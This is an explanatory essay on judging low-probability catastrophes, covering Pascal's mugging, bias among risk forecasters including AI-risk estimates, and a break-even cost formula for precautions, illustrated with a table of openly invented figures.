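If a disaster is bad enough, even a tiny probability of it seems to justify any sacrifice. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) shows how similar reasoning can lead someone to give his wallet to an unarmed mugger. The mugger claims to have magic powers, and the philosopher Blaise Pascal thinks there is a one-in-10-quadrillion chance that the mugger will keep any promise he makes. The mugger therefore offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life for the wallet. The expected gain is 100 happy days, and the wallet is worth only one to Pascal, so he hands it over.

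Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named the problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*, and said he had no satisfactory solution. In *Counting on numbers*, Baumann (2009) replies that Pascal can trust the mugger less as the promise grows. If a promise ten times as large is at least ten times less likely to be true, the mugger gains nothing by raising the offer. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) considers how much it would help Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own expected-value calculations.

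Ord and colleagues faced a similar objection, that their formula might rule out dropping a pencil because nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They answer that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. This works when neither choice has a plausible way of causing the disaster, but it doesn't work for a strangelet, because a collider that is switched off can't make one.

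*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* makes the problem harder because its mugger, who wants a free pint, relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action could affect it. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* replies that working to improve the long-term future is no stranger than voting, which also has only a small chance of making a difference. The comparison is fair when some evidence supports the small chance, as in an election.

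*Big Bang, Low Bar* says the objection hardly applies to AI, because the probabilities that people claim are far from tiny. A probability of 3 per cent is indeed far from tiny, though the claimed probabilities may be wrong. Bostrom's mugger, by contrast, has no evidence for his powers and strengthens his case only by promising more. An argument that also relies on bigger stakes instead of evidence deserves suspicion.

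### Who warns and who reassures

Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons why estimates of AI risk might be too high. People often go into AI research because they believe AI can change the world. Among people who work on AI safety, giving a high probability of doom has become a way to show commitment. Forecasting also attracts people who already worry about these risks.

People who say a risk is small also have interests. The wartime physicists wanted to build the bomb, and the laboratories that commissioned the collider reviews wanted to switch on their machines. Ord and colleagues expect bias in both directions, because advocates hope to find safety and protesters hope to find danger.

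The public is also more likely to hear from scientists who predict a catastrophe than from those who don't. If 200 scientists independently check a harmless experiment and each has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it could cause a catastrophe, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one will. That person is likely to speak up, while the others have little reason to publish an article saying they found no danger.

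A bias is a reason to check an argument more carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues suggest having one team try to assess the risk objectively and another try to prove that it is real, then having the two criticise each other's work. It also helps to ask what someone loses by reaching a conclusion, as with the biologists who gave up their plans for mirror bacteria.

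### When a precaution is worth its cost

People can disagree about how likely a disaster is and still agree on what to do. A precaution is worth buying if

*p* × *s* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of the disaster, *s* the share of the risk that the precaution removes, *L* the loss and *C* the cost. The break-even probability is therefore *C* ÷ (*s* × *L*).

Suppose a new technology might cause a disaster that costs $10 trillion, and experts can say only that the probability is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. That range is too wide for anyone to credibly publish a single figure. These numbers are invented, as are the costs and effects in this table.

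| Precaution | Cost | Share of risk removed | Break-even probability | Easy to reverse? | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent review of the argument | $5 million | 10% | 1 in 200,000 | Yes | Yes |
| One-year pause in a few experiments | $200 million | 25% | 1 in 12,500 | Yes | Yes |
| Stockpiles and monitoring | $10 billion | 50% | 1 in 500 | Partly | Depends on the probability |
| Permanent ban on a useful field | $500 billion | 50% | 1 in 10 | No | No |

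The review and the pause are worthwhile at every probability in the experts' range and the ban at none, so only the decision about stockpiles needs a better estimate. The table also shows the flaw in the "if and then" reasoning that Nordmann criticised, which goes straight from a bare possibility to the kind of measure in the last row.

A ban on making mirror bacteria would sacrifice little, so it might be justified even if the probability of harm is very low. A ban on all research into mirror molecules would sacrifice more, so it would need a higher probability of harm to justify it.

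The result also depends on the size of the loss. If the disaster were a hundred times as bad, the break-even probability for the permanent ban would be 1 in 1,000, which is inside the experts' range. If the loss included everybody who might ever live, almost any precaution would pass the test, which is the problem in Pascal's mugging. Anyone who proposes a very costly measure for the sake of people who might live in the future should at least say whether it would still be worth it for the people alive today.

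Some precautions could also make things worse. Secret research on a defence might start an arms race. In that case *s* would be negative, and the research would not be justified however likely the danger was. This is another reason to begin with measures that require little sacrifice and are easy to reverse, such as the biologists' pause of 1974. A review can also change the estimate of *p*. If it found the danger much more likely than 1 in 100, even the permanent ban might become worth considering.
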